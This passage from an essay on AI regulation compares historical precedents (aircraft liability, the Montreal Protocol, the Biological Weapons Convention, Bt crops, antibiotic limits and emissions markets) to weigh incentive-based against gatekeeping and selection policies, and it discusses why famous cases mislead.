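Suppose an accident costs $1 million and the manufacturer pays 60% of it. A $500 precaution by the owner that lowers the chance of an accident by one in a thousand saves $1,000 on average, but only $400 of that goes to the owner, who therefore skips it. Reducing the manufacturer's share gives the owner more reason to be careful and the manufacturer less.

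The study complicates the case for making AI developers pay more, because accidents fell when manufacturers became liable for less. But it cannot show that liability fails to improve design, since the aircraft were already built. Its lesson for AI applies to businesses that deploy models. A hospital, for example, may check an AI system's advice less carefully if it expects the developer to pay for every error. Patients have no comparable control over the risk, so making them bear the loss would do little to reduce it.

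Liability also changed which aircraft were flying. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. People kept flying old aircraft, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35%. Some bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. An incentive policy had thus selected for more dangerous aircraft. Heavy liability for new AI models could have a similar result if customers stayed with older, less safe models or turned to open-weight ones for which nobody takes responsibility.

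### Two treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. The treaty bars members from trading those substances with non-members, so a country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers.

Such a penalty can draw in more countries as membership grows. Suppose a country saves 4 by staying out but loses 10 × m in trade, where m is the share of world trade that members control. It joins once m exceeds 40%, which raises m for the next country. Below that level, no country joins. The treaty could start above the threshold because its early supporters, the United States and Western Europe, made much of the world's supply.

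Closing a market to non-members is both a sanction and a screen, because it stops their products from spreading whether or not the makers reform. The treaty also had advantages unrelated to its design. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and cheating left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

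The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's official custodians, yet it ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Other members could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In the race game, the chance of detection was so low that the treaty's ban barely changed the payoffs.

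An AI agreement could include a trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's, with chip-making countries refusing to supply countries that don't join. Verification would be somewhere between the two treaties in difficulty. A very large data centre is easier to find than a weapons laboratory, but a small training run can't be detected by measuring the atmosphere, as CFC emissions can. Developers also have no substitute to sell in place of their most capable models.

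### Comparing the two records

Few of these cases belong entirely to one toolkit. The table lists the main way each one worked and any important side effect.

| Precedent | Route | Result | What decided it | Does that hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuges for Bt crops | Selection among insects, through a duty on farmers | Pest stayed susceptible in Arizona, became resistant in India | Whether farmers planted refuges | Only the problem of compliance carries over |
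| Danish antibiotic limits | Selection among bacteria, through bans and a limit on vets' profits | Resistance in chickens fell from 73% to under 3% | The drug that rewarded resistance disappeared | Yes, where a regulator can find what rewards a fault |
| Muir's hens | Selection | Deaths fell from 68% to 8.8% | One breeder judged whole families | Inside a company, but not across the market |
| US drug approval after 1962 | Both | New drugs fell from 42 to 16 a year; benefit uncertain | Trials predict ordinary use | Partly, since models may recognise tests |
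| CoCom | Selection by nationality, with a reward for smuggling | No reliable estimate | Suppliers had to act together | Largely for chips, but not for methods |
| Sulphur dioxide market | Mainly incentives | Emissions fell by 36% | Continuous measurement and a high fine | No direct measure of harm exists |
| Aircraft liability | Incentives, with a selection effect on the fleet | Accidents fell by 11 to 14% when owners bore the loss | Owners and pilots controlled much of the risk | For businesses that deploy AI, but not for the public |
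| Montreal Protocol | Incentives and closed markets | About 99% phase-out | Trade penalties, substitutes and detection | Chips could supply a penalty, but substitutes are lacking |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Incentives | Large secret Soviet programme | No verification | Yes, unless countries can check compliance |

Incentive tools have the clearer measured successes among policies that governed companies and the public. The sulphur market and the aircraft law both changed conduct on a large scale, and researchers could compare the results with what would plausibly have happened otherwise. Muir's result is at least as clear, but he controlled the breeding of a single flock. In the approval and export cases, where governments tried to control what others could sell or buy, the drawbacks are much better documented than the benefits.

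Much of this difference comes from the kind of harm involved. The aircraft study's sample included 1,778 accidents in 1993. Chance alone would typically move such a total by about 42 a year, so a policy that prevents 150 accidents stands out. If an AI catastrophe would happen once every 50 years on average without a licence, and a licence halves the risk, the chance of 50 years without a catastrophe is 61% with the licence and 37% without it. Such a period would therefore be weak evidence that the licence worked, although the licence might have been well worthwhile.

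Governments therefore tend to choose gates where they can't tolerate a single failure, and these are the cases where success is hardest to measure. Comparing only the published estimates would undervalue gates. But a year without a failure doesn't prove that a gate works. Its supporters could look for more frequent signs, such as how many rejected products later prove dangerous elsewhere, or how many faults inspectors find that the developer had missed. The FDA's review of older drugs was a check of this kind.

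Selection policies also relied on incentives more than their name suggests. Refuges protected Bt cotton only where farmers planted them, whereas Muir could choose which hens reproduced. An AI regulator will seldom have as much control as Muir did, so a policy meant to change what spreads will usually need to make compliance worthwhile for the companies or users who do the copying.

The incentive policies also needed some of what a gate provides, such as measurement or the power to exclude. The sulphur market had a fixed limit on total pollution and measuring instruments to enforce it. The Montreal Protocol could shut products out of members' markets. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither measurement nor exclusion and is the clearest failure among the incentive cases.

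### Why famous precedents mislead

These nine cases are well known, often because something striking happened in them, so they are not a fair sample of either toolkit. In Denmark, for example, antibiotic resistance in chickens fell by more than 90%, much more than restrictions on farm antibiotics usually achieve. *A Review of Potential Public Health Impacts* reports that a systematic review of many such restrictions found a reduction of only 10 to 15% in animals.

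The record for Bt crops is closer to complete. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) examined 73 cases, each covering one pest's response to one Bt protein in one country. Resistance had made the crop less effective in 26 of them, up from three in 2005. Another 17 showed early signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. Judging from a single place would be misleading, because resistance management seems to have worked in Arizona but failed in India. The full count can also mislead, because the 30 include pests that have had less time to adapt.

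Incentive policies have forgotten failures too. In the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, governments gave out so many allowances that the price fell almost to zero in 2007. A fair account of how incentive policies typically perform would include this case alongside the success of the American sulphur market.

Governments also choose which problems to try a policy on. They agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals when companies were close to having substitutes, and the sulphur market opened when low-sulphur coal was becoming cheap. Both policies may look more powerful than they were because governments adopted them once the problems had become easier to solve. AI companies are most willing to accept a rule that costs them little, so an early success with such a rule would be weak evidence of how the same instrument would perform when holding back was expensive.

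Researchers also tend to study the policies that are easiest to evaluate. The aircraft law could be evaluated rigorously because it applied at a sharp age limit, a feature unrelated to whether the law was good. Most policies start everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group. Staggered start dates for AI rules would produce better precedents, provided that regulators also published the results of the rules that failed.
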